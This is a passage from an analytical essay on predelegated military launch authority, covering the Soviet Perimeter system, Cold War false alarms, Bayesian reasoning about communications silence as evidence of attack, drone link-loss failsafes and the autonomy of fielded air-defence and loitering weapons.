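On 13 November 1984 the Soviet military tested much of this chain with real rockets. According to Blair, the General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent the fail-deadly message to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket, a version of the SS-20 missile, at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order, and one SS-18 launched and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, but saw nothing unusual in them. Blair learned their significance from Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed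 key details.

The test is good evidence that a rocket could relay an order from a headquarters to a missile in a distant silo. But no bombs had exploded and the General Staff was alive, so the test could not show how reliably the sensors would recognise an attack or what a crew would do if they believed their country had just been destroyed.

Thompson says that the system came into service in 1985. The Russian defence ministry's website gives 1986, according to Ryabikhin.

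### What the crew decided

Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team had to be present "to carry out certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who helped build Perimeter, described a bigger role for the crew. He told Thompson that if there were explosions and all communications had failed, the people in the bunker "can" launch, and he asked to underline the word. Hoffman describes three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground, with a checklist that asked whether the leaders had switched the system on, whether all contact with them had stopped, and whether there was evidence of nuclear strikes. If the answer to all three was yes, the officers had the power to launch. He calls them "relatively junior" in a passage quoted in The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*. Thompson thinks the person in charge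 might have been a minister sent there during the crisis, or a 25-year-old fresh from the military academy.

In both accounts, a launch needed someone to carry out a procedure, and that person could stop it by doing nothing. The accounts differ on whether this was allowed. In Blair's version, an officer who distrusted the sensors and did nothing would apparently have been disobeying orders, while in Yarynich's he would have been doing his job. Podvig says that nobody outside knows how much freedom the crew had.

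A few witnesses said that Perimeter needed no crew at all. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told an American interviewer in December 1992 that the system would launch every remaining missile without anyone pushing a button. The National Security Archive holds the record of that conversation. *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010) summarises an account by Vitalii Kataev, a defence adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, in which the leaders could either fire the command rockets directly or remove a block and let the sensors trigger the launch.

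Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, contradicted both men nine months later. He says in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) that he and his staff designed the sensor trigger and that two senior officials approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, evidently chief of the General Staff at the time, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and it "was never realized".

If Surikov was right, Korobushin told the Americans that a device he had helped to reject was working. He had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, so he is unlikely to have been confused about what they contained. He may have been exaggerating, since he brought the system up to show that PD-59 would have been futile. The interview record, which is based on notes, may also mistakenly combine two different designs. Kataev offers little independent support for the automatic version,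 because Korobushin gave the interview in Kataev's office and Kataev took part. Surikov's account is more believable partly because engineers seldom volunteer that their superiors rejected their work.

Two other insiders supported him. General Andrian Danilevich, an adviser to the chief of the General Staff, said the Soviets had explored automatic systems but stopped because they were "too dangerous and unreliable" (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). Yarynich said the high command had turned down several such designs before 1985.

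The best evidence is a 1985 Central Committee paper by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the committee's military industry department, which Podvig published in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). Belyakov complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" that the top command would activate in a crisis. He probably would not have asked for a system that the country already had. Podvig concluded that the Soviet Union never built an automatic system, and that Perimeter was only a means of getting launch orders through when other communications had failed. The 1985 paper cannot rule out a later change of policy, but Podvig wrote in 2025 that the idea never won enough support among the leadership and that Soviet forces never operated in this mode.

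Much of the confusion about Perimeter comes from the name "Dead Hand", which some writers use for the rejected automatic design and others for Perimeter itself. Perimeter most probably gathered evidence and delivered the order automatically, but left the crew a decision of some kind between those two steps.

### Whether this was predelegation

Blair wrote in 2014 that the Soviets "eschewed" predelegation, which was unacceptable in a political culture of top-down control, and instead built a system that automated retaliation. He had drawn the contrast less sharply in 1993, when he called predelegation America's own version of the doomsday machine, with less technology and more people holding launch authority.

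Whether Perimeter gave officers launch authority depends on how automated it was. If sensors would have fired the command rockets, the leaders made the decision themselves in advance, and no officer ever held it. If the crew had to decide, as most of the evidence suggests, the arrangement was predelegation, regardless of what Soviet officials would have called it. Even a fully automatic version would have granted authority in advance, but to a machine.

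Blair is right that the Soviet arrangement was very different from the American one. Eisenhower's commanders held their authority for years, while the bunker crew would have received theirs during a crisis, from leaders who knew something of the situation. The Soviet conditions were also stricter in one important way, because the crew could act only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, while an American commander abroad could be the first to use a nuclear weapon.

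With Perimeter, Soviet leaders gave up choosing who would receive launch authority. They would have had to rely on whoever was on shift, whereas Eisenhower had relied on commanders he knew. The crew apparently could not choose targets. Korobushin said that the system would launch everything that was left and that Soviet forces never planned selective strikes.

### The case that Perimeter made war less likely

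Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that the main purpose of Perimeter was to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. Zheleznyakov said that it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". Set out in full, their argument has six steps:

1. A leader who hears that missiles are on the way has only minutes to decide, and the warning may be false. Radars malfunction, and a flock of geese can look like an incoming warhead.
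2. If waiting may destroy the ability to retaliate, the leader has a strong reason to launch at once.
3. With Perimeter switched on, retaliation will follow even if the leader waits and is killed.
4. Waiting therefore costs much less than before.
5. Waiting also settles the question, since nuclear explosions at home are far easier to confirm than missile launches on another continent.
6. A leader who has Perimeter is therefore less likely to start a nuclear war over a false alarm.

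The reasoning is logical, because a leader with less to lose by waiting will want to be surer before launching. The dispute is over the facts in steps 2 and 3.

Podvig doubts that Soviet leaders were under much pressure to launch early. They planned to retaliate against a fairly small set of targets and accepted that they would lose many missiles first. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document he cites, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. On this view, leaders could wait to launch even without Perimeter, which mattered mainly if an attack killed them or destroyed their headquarters.

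Surikov, by contrast, said that leaders who understood the Soviet systems did not believe they could absorb an attack and respond effectively, so the basic Soviet posture was to strike first. Korobushin denied that anyone on his side could have started a nuclear war, but said that the main aim of his work had been a system able to launch as soon as it detected enemy launches. Moscow's decision could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. If both men were right, Soviet leaders faced plenty of pressure to launch early, which Perimeter could relieve, but the military was also spending heavily on the ability to launch before being hit.

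The guarantee in step 3 was also limited, because Perimeter could ensure that an order went out but not that many missiles remained to receive it. General Viktor Yesin, who ran the rocket forces' main staff in the 1990s, said in a 2018 interview translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* that by the time the system was working, "we will already have few means remaining". He also said that Russia would have to plan to strike first if the United States put missiles in Europe again, so he evidently did not think that Perimeter had removed the pressure to fire early. Blair's 2014 account similarly argues that doubts about every method of retaliation, including "doomsday machinery", left both superpowers preferring to strike first in a crisis.

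Thompson writes that Perimeter restrained Soviet leaders well during the tensest days of the Cold War, but he gives no example of a leader who held back because of it. He dates its entry into service to 1985, after some of the most dangerous years had passed. His argument is a good reason to expect some restraint from a leader who trusted the system, but there is little evidence that Perimeter ever prevented a launch.

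### Secrecy, false alarms and an obedient crew

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Hoffman thinks this was a dangerous mistake, because it gave up the system's value as a deterrent. George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the 1980s, told Thompson that he knew nothing of the system. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the Soviet Union's lead arms negotiator when engineers were building it, did not know about it either.

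Zheleznyakov's argument holds despite this objection, since a system meant to calm Soviet leaders works as long as they know about it. But because Perimeter was secret, an American planner tempted to strike the Kremlin had no reason to think that the Soviets would still retaliate. Belyakov seems to have understood this, because his 1985 proposal called for "a notification to the adversary". Yarynich also thought that the government should have announced Perimeter. The government kept it secret partly for fear that the Americans would work out how to disable it.

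Thompson also asked Yarynich what would happen if a computer virus, an earthquake, a reactor meltdown and a power cut together made it look as if war had begun. Yarynich replied that a human would still be there to prevent a launch. Korobushin, asked a similar question about earthquakes, said that the system was off and that the leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

That answer is good for peacetime but poor for a crisis, when Blair thinks the risk of an accidental launch clearly rises. Podvig notes that leaders would not find it very hard to send the preliminary command, because it does not launch anything. The feature that lets them wait calmly may therefore also make them readier to switch the system on, and it would then be active for longer, when a mistake could be fatal. Podvig also reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic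 collision with a large asteroid. But that target does not cover a launch by a crew misled by its instruments, because the crew would have full authority to launch.

A single stray missile is perhaps the worst case. Podvig says Soviet leaders might not have responded to one nuclear explosion if they thought it was an accident. But a missile that hit Moscow could kill the leaders and cut communications with the General Staff at the same time. The crew would then find every condition met, and would have to decide whether this was an accident or a war without being able to ask anyone.

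Thompson doubted that the officers in the bunker would stop to think, because they would have a checklist and armies train soldiers to follow them. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

Hoffman calls the crew a "human firewall", and a Soviet officer did once stop a false alarm from going further. In September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at an early-warning centre, decided that a satellite report of American missile launches was wrong. But he could look for visual confirmation and report to a higher command centre, whereas a Perimeter crew would be deciding because higher command was not answering.

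A crew that feels free to refuse also makes retaliation less certain, and that certainty is supposed to let leaders wait. Yarynich's defence of Perimeter therefore faces the always/never dilemma, and the Soviet designers seem to have left three or four people in a bunker to resolve it.

### What is known about it now

Official Russian statements about Perimeter are few and short. According to Ryabikhin, General Sergei Karakayev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed to a Russian newspaper in 2011 that the system existed and was still on combat duty. In November 2020, President Vladimir Putin said that Russia had almost finished a command post for its nuclear forces that could survive a nuclear strike. The Moscow Times mentioned Perimeter in its report on the speech but did not quote Putin mentioning it.

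Retired officers have said more, but their accounts differ. Yesin said in 2018 that the system was working and "even improved", but did not explain how. Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel whose account also appears on Russian Defense Policy, wrote that Russia took the system off duty in June 1995 at American insistence. Karakayev's statement is better evidence than Timoshenko's because Karakayev was the serving commander, but both could be true if Russia later brought the system back.

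Press reports add less evidence than their number suggests, because some share sources. The ABC News report on whether the system survived, *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009), drew mainly on Thompson, who had relied heavily on Yarynich. Yarynich told Thompson that engineers were continually upgrading Perimeter, but he was not sure whether the crew would now use a button or a key. Ryabikhin mentions, as unconfirmed, a claim that artificial intelligence software runs the central part of the system.

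In a February 2025 paper, Podvig says he thinks Russian command arrangements have probably kept their basic Soviet form, because the reasons Soviet planners preferred to wait before launching have not changed. But Russia's published nuclear policy now leaves room for firing sooner. The 2020 version allows nuclear use after reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies, and a 2024 amendment extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. A leader who acted on that policy would launch before any explosion had confirmed the attack, without the wait that Perimeter was supposed to make possible. Podvig warns that the wording may be meant mainly to keep an attacker uncertain.

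## When silence counts as evidence of attack

A Perimeter crew would have acted because nobody in Moscow answered, and some of Eisenhower's commanders could act if they could not reach the president. In such an arrangement, loss of contact can force the holder of the authority to decide alone. It can also be evidence of an attack, since an attack can cut communications. An admiral whose radio fails in a storm has nobody to ask, but the failure is not evidence that a war has begun.

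### The Atlantic commander's rule

The instructions to the head of the Strategic Air Command separated these two uses, at least in the text censors have released. For retaliation, the Joint Chiefs of Staff treated a confirmed nuclear attack and a loss of contact as separate conditions. The loss of contact explained only why the commander would be acting alone, so he needed other evidence of the attack.

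The Atlantic commander's version, which the Office of the Historian has published, gave more weight to silence. He had to work out every possible way of making contact beforehand and be ready to use them all to find out whether an attack had taken place. If these procedures showed that communications were impossible, he could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States".

The later section on retaliation cites a numbered paragraph for the procedure for authenticating a nuclear attack, and the communications rule seems to appear at about that paragraph. The deletions make it hard to be sure, but a lack of any response from the commander's country may have counted as proof of a nuclear attack on it.

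The rule was partly a restraint, because it stopped him from drawing conclusions from one dead line. An officer who fails to get through on a dozen routes has learned more than an officer who has tried only one. The Joint Chiefs also told him to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets, which left some time for a link to come back. Still, even a thorough check could establish only that communications were out, and the strength of that as evidence of an attack depended on how often they went out for other reasons.

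### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much this matters. In this case it takes the form:

odds of attack after silence = odds before × (chance of silence if attacked ÷ chance of silence if not attacked)

The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real force. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given occasion is 1 in 10,000. An attack would cause silence 90 percent of the time. Without an attack, storms, broken equipment and other problems would still cause silence 1 percent of the time.

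In a million such occasions, there would be 100 attacks, and 90 of them would cause silence. There would be no attack on the other 999,900 occasions, but the lines would still go dead on about 10,000 of them. A commander who hears nothing is therefore facing an attack on 90 occasions out of roughly 10,090, or about 0.9 percent of the time. Silence makes an attack about 90 times more likely than before, but a commander who assumed one would still be wrong more than 99 times in 100.

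Suppose he also has a sensor that detects nuclear explosions. It gives a signal in 95 percent of attacks and a false one on only 1 in 10,000 other occasions, and these rates are the same whether or not the lines are working. The sensor would then give a signal in about 86 of the 90 silences during an attack, and in about one of the 10,000 silences without one. If the lines are silent and the sensor gives a signal, the chance of an attack is about 99 percent.

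Jamming changes the result. If an opponent is blocking radio links so heavily that silence is 80 percent likely even without an attack, the figures are these:

| What the commander knows | Chance of attack if innocent silence is rare (1%) | Chance of attack under heavy jamming (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Silence | 0.9% | 0.011% |
| Silence and a detonation signal | 99% | 52% |

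The sensor works as well under jamming as without it. The commander's estimate of the probability of attack drops from 99 to 52 percent because the silence is now only weak evidence. With the detonation signal alone, his estimate would have been about 49 percent.

The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the silence. In a crisis grave enough to put that chance at 1 in 100, silence would raise it to about 48 percent, so a commander is right to worry more about silence when war already looks possible. But an opponent is also most likely to jam communications during a crisis, and with the heavy jamming in the table, the same silence would raise the chance of attack only to about 1.1 percent. Commanders in the Pacific routinely lost contact, so they would also have needed to put the chance of innocent silence higher than 1 percent.

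### When one fault produces both signals

The 99 percent figure assumes that whatever causes an innocent silence does not also make a false detonation signal more likely. The Strategic Air Command made a similar assumption on 24 November 1961, when several telephone lines went dead together, and wrongly treated the failures as independent.

Before dawn that day, with the Berlin crisis still tense, lights at the command's headquarters in Omaha suggested that something had happened to the early-warning radars in the Arctic. Fryklund (1962) reports in *4-Minute Nightmare*, written for *The Washington Star*, that officers tried to check with Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs and found those lines dead too. Intelligence had seen no Soviet preparations for a strike, but the circuits were duplicated, so in theory the lines and the radar links could not all fail at once. General Thomas Power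 ordered his alert bombers, loaded with hydrogen bombs, to the runways.

The backup lines all ran through a single point. According to Phillips, in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado interrupted all of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) attributes the failure to a single AT&T switch and reports that the company had assured the government it was providing separate circuits.

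Under the illustrative figures, an officer who believes he has three independent lines, each dead 1 percent of the time, will put the chance of losing all three by accident at one in a million. If an attack would probably cut them all, silence alone will lead him to put the chance of an attack at about 99 percent. But if the three lines share a relay station that fails 1 percent of the time, the correct figure is still about 0.9 percent.

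Accounts differ on what ended the alarm. Fryklund credits the return of the lines after about four minutes, while Phillips and the Union of Concerned Scientists credit the crew of a B-52 circling near Thule, Greenland, who reached the radar station there by radio. If the second version is right, the evidence that ended the alarm came by a route that did not pass through Colorado.

Power took the silence as a reason to get ready but not as proof of attack. This was sensible because a 1 percent chance of attack is far too low to justify a nuclear strike but high enough to justify starting the bombers' engines. Fryklund stressed that even if the bombers had taken off, they would have turned back unless they received a further order. However, a technician who had served at Plattsburgh Air Force Base later told Phillips that the order first arrived there as the highest level of alert, under which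 crews were to fly straight to their targets, and that a correction came before any bomber left. This is one man's memory, but if it is accurate, the precaution was less safe than the newspaper's readers were told.

The obvious remedy was a separate way to detect explosions, which Perimeter's sensors later provided. In the United States, Western Union began designing a "bomb alarm" in 1959 and completed it in 1962. It covered about 100 military sites and cities, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm*. A declassified history from NORAD, the continental air defence command, says the Defense Department ordered another system early in 1960, which was to start with the area around Washington. So the Atlantic commander received his rule about silence before either network was ready.

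The bomb alarm malfunctioned during the great power cut in the north-eastern United States in November 1965. Its displays showed green when a sensor was working, yellow when it had lost contact and red when it had seen a nuclear flash. Every alarm in the area should have turned yellow, but circuit errors turned two red, in different cities, so the display looked as it might have in a nuclear attack. The command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning went on full alert, though Phillips says that the military apparently did not. The museum describes the sensors as insensitive to electrical surges, which may be true of the sensors themselves but would not have protected the wiring behind them.

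A power cut can cause both the silence and a false detonation signal. The worked example assumed that a false signal accompanies one innocent silence in 10,000, which puts the chance of attack at 99 percent when silence and a signal occur together. If the rate is one in 100, that chance falls to 46 percent, and if it is one in ten, the chance falls to 8 percent.

A worse example nearly occurred at Thule. *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026) explains that the Air Force kept a bomber circling there so that its crew could tell whether a communications blackout meant a technical fault or nuclear war. On 21 January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Phillips believes there could have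 been one, because the design of the weapons did not rule it out. A nuclear explosion would have silenced both the base's radio and the bomber's relay and turned the bomb alarm red, so the bomber's own weapons would have produced false evidence of an attack.

Newer equipment still fails this way. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that in October 2010 a launch centre in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for nearly an hour because of a badly installed circuit card.

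### What drones do when the link fails

An uncrewed aircraft can lose its radio link at any time, so someone has to decide before take-off what it will do if that happens. ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used open-source autopilot programs, offer much the same choices. According to ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, a helicopter-type drone normally counts its link to the ground station as lost after five seconds without a "heartbeat" message. The user can set it to land, return to its launch point, continue a pre-programmed mission or do nothing. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* adds hovering or circling on the spot and, in more serious cases, stopping the motors. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) mentions another option for military drones, which is to self-destruct so that the enemy cannot capture them.

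Each choice gives an opponent with a jammer something different:

| After losing its link, the drone | What an opponent can achieve by jamming |
|---|---|
| Returns to base | Ends its mission without firing a shot |
| Circles or hovers | Holds it in place while its battery or fuel runs down |
| Lands | May capture it |
| Destroys itself | Removes it for good |
| Continues its mission | Little, though its operator can no longer stop it |

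An opponent can sometimes choose how a drone responds to losing its link. An ArduPilot drone that would normally return home lands instead if it also has no satellite navigation, so an opponent who jams both signals may bring it down in territory they control.

These programs come from civilian and hobby flying, and none of the responses they list involves firing a weapon. They mostly respond to silence by doing less. That makes sense given the causes ArduPilot lists, which are the operator switching off the ground station, the drone flying out of range, a radio losing power and a wire coming loose. PX4 normally makes the drone hold its position briefly before most emergency actions, so that the user can notice and override them.

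Restored contact does not automatically undo the response, however. An ArduPilot drone that has started for home keeps going after the link comes back, until the pilot selects another mode. That is harmless for a drone flying home, but a weapon that gained permission to attack through silence would need a built-in rule that ends the permission once contact returns. Eisenhower's commanders were likewise supposed to lose their authority as soon as they could reach the president.

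### A trigger within the enemy's reach

Silence was weak evidence in 1961 because equipment breaks. It is even weaker in a war between armies with drones, because each side is trying to cause it. The defence publisher Janes notes in its account of the Ukrainian attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 that Russia has used electronic warfare extensively against Ukrainian drones. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that "some drones lost signal" during that attack, which is good evidence that links were lost but does not give a rate. Armies have little reason to publish how often they lose their links, and the rate must vary a great deal with place and equipment. The 80 percent in the worked example is therefore an assumption about bad conditions, not a measurement.

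A drone's radio link is easy to cut. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) reports that small drones often share frequencies with Wi-Fi and other consumer devices, and that even moderate-power jammers can break the connection completely. In real-world demonstrations, modest interference has forced commercial drones into their emergency modes.

An army might program its armed drones to attack without further orders if they lose contact. An opponent could then cut contact deliberately, to waste the drones on decoys or to make the army fire first and take the blame. A third party that wanted the two sides to fight could do the same. But an accidental trigger is more likely. If unidentified drones approach an air base, its officers might switch on jammers to prevent an attack, without knowing that losing the signal will make the drones attack.

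The opposite rule, under which drones always return home when they lose contact, is also risky because an opponent can disable the whole force with a jammer. This vulnerability is a large part of why armies want autonomous weapons. It is the always/never dilemma again, except that the enemy now has some control over both kinds of failure.

A second source of evidence would help less than it did in the nuclear case, because an opponent can put out dummy tanks or transmit false navigation signals more easily than it can fake a nuclear explosion over Washington. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons lists degraded communications, jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. A single electronic warfare unit could deliberately cause several of these at once.

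Silence can also trigger many weapons at once. Drones in a swarm pass messages to each other, and *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) warns that the loss of one link can spread until the whole network has lost contact. If each drone had permission to attack when it lost contact, fifty drones responding this way would be no better evidence of an enemy attack than one, because all fifty would be reacting to the same jammer.

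### Whether silence adds any authority

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, gives a good reply to much of this in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz 2025). He argues that people exercise their judgement before they launch a weapon. He imagines an air-to-air missile with AI targeting, used where communications do not work. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator fires the missile, and it finds its target with nobody able to overrule it. On this view, a weapon that is out of contact has no new authority and only carries out a decision that someone has already made.

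This seems right for the missile. Its operator never expected to contact it after launch, so jamming cannot change what it is authorized to do, and nobody treats its silence as evidence about the enemy.

The Ukrainian attack of June 2025 is a harder case. ArduPilot kept the drones on their paths when pilots temporarily lost signal, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). The SBU described a more advanced system, in which drones that had lost signal used artificial intelligence to follow a planned route and the warhead went off on contact with a "specifically designated target". In both accounts, people had chosen the targets, and losing the signal did not add any. But Janes thinks operators probably took manual control for the final approach when they could. A pilot with a working link could have turned away from a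 bomber that was already burning or proved to be a dummy. Losing the link removed that option, even though the order was the same.

A fair test is to compare what the weapon may do with and without a working link. If its permissions are the same, it is continuing its mission. If an operator must approve each attack while the link works, but the weapon may attack without approval once the link fails, then it gains authority from silence, regardless of how its orders are worded.

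The Department of Defense set a similar limit in its 2012 directive. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to ensure that, after losing communications, the weapons could attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected. The department replaced that directive with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The 2012 wording bars a supervised weapon from becoming independent when it loses communications, but it has little bearing on a weapon built to select its own targets.

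By contrast, Colonel Ryan Bell of the US Army, in *Navigating the Minefield* (2025), would permit limited autonomous responses where communications are denied, but only under strict conditions that people have programmed in advance. The strict conditions would help, but if the denial of communications triggers the permission, an enemy can meet that condition whenever it likes. The other conditions would then have to be good enough to prevent a wrongful attack by themselves.

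Even if a weapon is still carrying out its mission, its commander may no longer approve of that mission. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026), a study of flaws in open-source drone autopilots, describes an autopilot that kept flying a mission that was valid under an earlier safety policy but broke the new one. In another case, a drone that an operator had paused to avoid an obstacle could keep approaching it even though its mode had changed to "hold". Those drones mishandled new instructions, but a drone with no link does not receive them, so it will attack at noon on orders that its commander cancelled at eleven. This matters much more for an aircraft that can search for hours than for a missile that flies for a minute.

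Horowitz himself gives a more difficult example, an uncrewed aircraft "in an active war zone" with authority to attack enemy bombers. The war has already begun, so nobody needs to infer it from a loss of contact. But the same aircraft could be on patrol during a crisis, before anyone has fired, with orders to attack the bombers if it loses contact. Its authority would then resemble the Atlantic commander's, except that he had to try every available channel before treating silence as evidence of attack, while the aircraft might wait only five seconds without a heartbeat signal.

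## What autonomous weapons are authorised to do in advance

Most autonomous weapons in service are allowed to do much less than an aircraft that could start attacking bombers after five seconds of silence. The oldest shoot down incoming missiles, and crews have been able to switch some of these to automatic since the 1980s. Drones that can finish an attack without their operator have become common in Ukraine. Weapons meant to operate without a working radio link while searching the western Pacific for targets are mostly still being tested or planned.

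### Ship and ground air defences

The US Navy's Aegis system tracks aircraft and missiles and shoots them down from ships, and the Army's Patriot does much the same from the ground. Both have modes with different degrees of autonomy, according to *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023), a line-by-line commentary on Pentagon policy. Scharre led the group that drafted the policy's first version.

*Army of None* (2018) describes the settings on a ship's Aegis weapon system. The crew writes rules about characteristics such as an object's speed, height and heading. In the most automatic setting, the ship fires at anything that fits an active rule unless someone intervenes. In the others, a person has to act before the ship launches a missile. Nothing can fire in any setting until someone turns a key in the ship's combat centre.

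This grant of authority is fairly tight. The software can fire only after the captain has chosen the setting and a radar track fits a rule. The permitted targets are objects in the air, usually fast ones heading for the ship. The checks include an electronic request for identification, which friendly aircraft should answer, and the crew's chance to call off the shot. Ships can share radar data, so one may fire at something that only another can detect, but each captain still controls the launchers on board. The permission ends when the crew changes the setting or turns the key back. The weak point is that a rule can only describe how a missile flies, and other things sometimes fly the same way.

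Air defenders also have standard orders that widen or narrow their permission to fire as a crisis develops. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at aircraft they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. A single message can change what every battery in a region may do.

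### The 2003 Patriot shootings

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery asked the Tornado to identify itself electronically and got no answer, probably because of a fault on board. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired under rules of engagement that let them shoot at such a missile in self-defence.

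A person approved that shot, but the crew's permission to fire depended on an anti-radiation missile coming at them, and the computer had wrongly identified the Tornado as one. The board found the software's criteria too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than just the ones Iraq might have had. It also noted that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the computer would have reclassified it.

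The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that a fuller picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Poor contact removed a check on the authority the crew already had.

In a later incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile, without hurting anyone. On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. By then, units were keeping their launchers on standby to prevent accidental firing. According to *Army of None*, a screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so the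 order in effect gave it permission to fire, and it did so at once.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that war, while the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The panel recommended giving operators more control.

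### Drones that finish the attack

Most drones in Ukraine depend on a continuous link to an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this dependence their critical weakness. A single strike by a small piloted drone can require three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. Automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are now routine, and they are useful mainly when jamming worsens near the target.

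In the simplest version, the pilot selects a vehicle on the screen and the drone's software keeps following it after the pilot loses the picture. This advance authority is about as narrow as it can be. It covers one object that a person has seen, cannot pass to another drone, and expires within minutes, on impact or when the battery runs out. The main danger is that the software loses the vehicle behind trees and starts following a different one on the other side.

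Loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, can have much broader authority. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, searches an area for radar signals and dives on the source without further human approval. Launching it therefore authorises an attack on any radar of a suitable type that is switched on in that area. Limiting the targets to radars makes Harpy unlikely to hit civilian cars, but does not prevent it from attacking the radar of an army that has just agreed to a ceasefire.

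Russia's V2U drone may go further. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that the drone could search for and choose targets by itself. CSIS writes that no one has fielded complete autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later in the same paper it says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". These statements conflict unless "fielding" is used more loosely the second time. It seems safest to treat the V2U as a weapon that Russia is trying out in combat, with unknown rules about what it may attack.

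### Weapons for a Pacific war

American planners expect China to attack their satellites and radio links early in any war over Taiwan. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US forces in the region, told *The Washington Post* in 2024 that he wanted to fill the Taiwan Strait with uncrewed weapons to make it a "hellscape" for an invading force for a month while help arrived. In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, thought the programme might hasten decisions about letting machines kill.

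Some weapons of this general kind already exist. From the 1980s the Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly a search pattern beyond the horizon and attack a ship it found. The Navy retired it in the 1990s, apparently without ever firing one in combat. A newer missile, LRASM, has been ready for use on bombers since 2018. People select its target beforehand, but it can find that target when jamming has blocked satellite navigation and its data link. In 2025 the Air Force began test flights of uncrewed jets that would fight alongside crewed ones.

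The Pentagon's organisation for autonomous weapons is growing faster than the published rules. According to CSIS, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced Replicator, began with $225 million, and the Pentagon then requested roughly $54 billion for it in the 2027 budget. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new four-star command for such weapons is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The approved mission is about building and sustaining uncrewed forces cheaply and quickly, and does not specify who could open an area of sea to automatic attack, or for how long.

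The table below roughly compares the three kinds of system. Its last column describes what planners would need to decide, since no government has published a grant of advance authority for these systems.

| | Air defence in automatic mode | Drone that finishes an attack without its link | Pacific weapon that searches for targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Fielded | Fielded | A few fielded, most in testing or proposed |
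| Holder | Fire-control software on a ship or in a battery | Tracking software on the drone | Software on each weapon, or on a network that directs many |
| Trigger | A radar track that fits a preset rule | The pilot's choice of target | Launch, or an order opening an area to attack |
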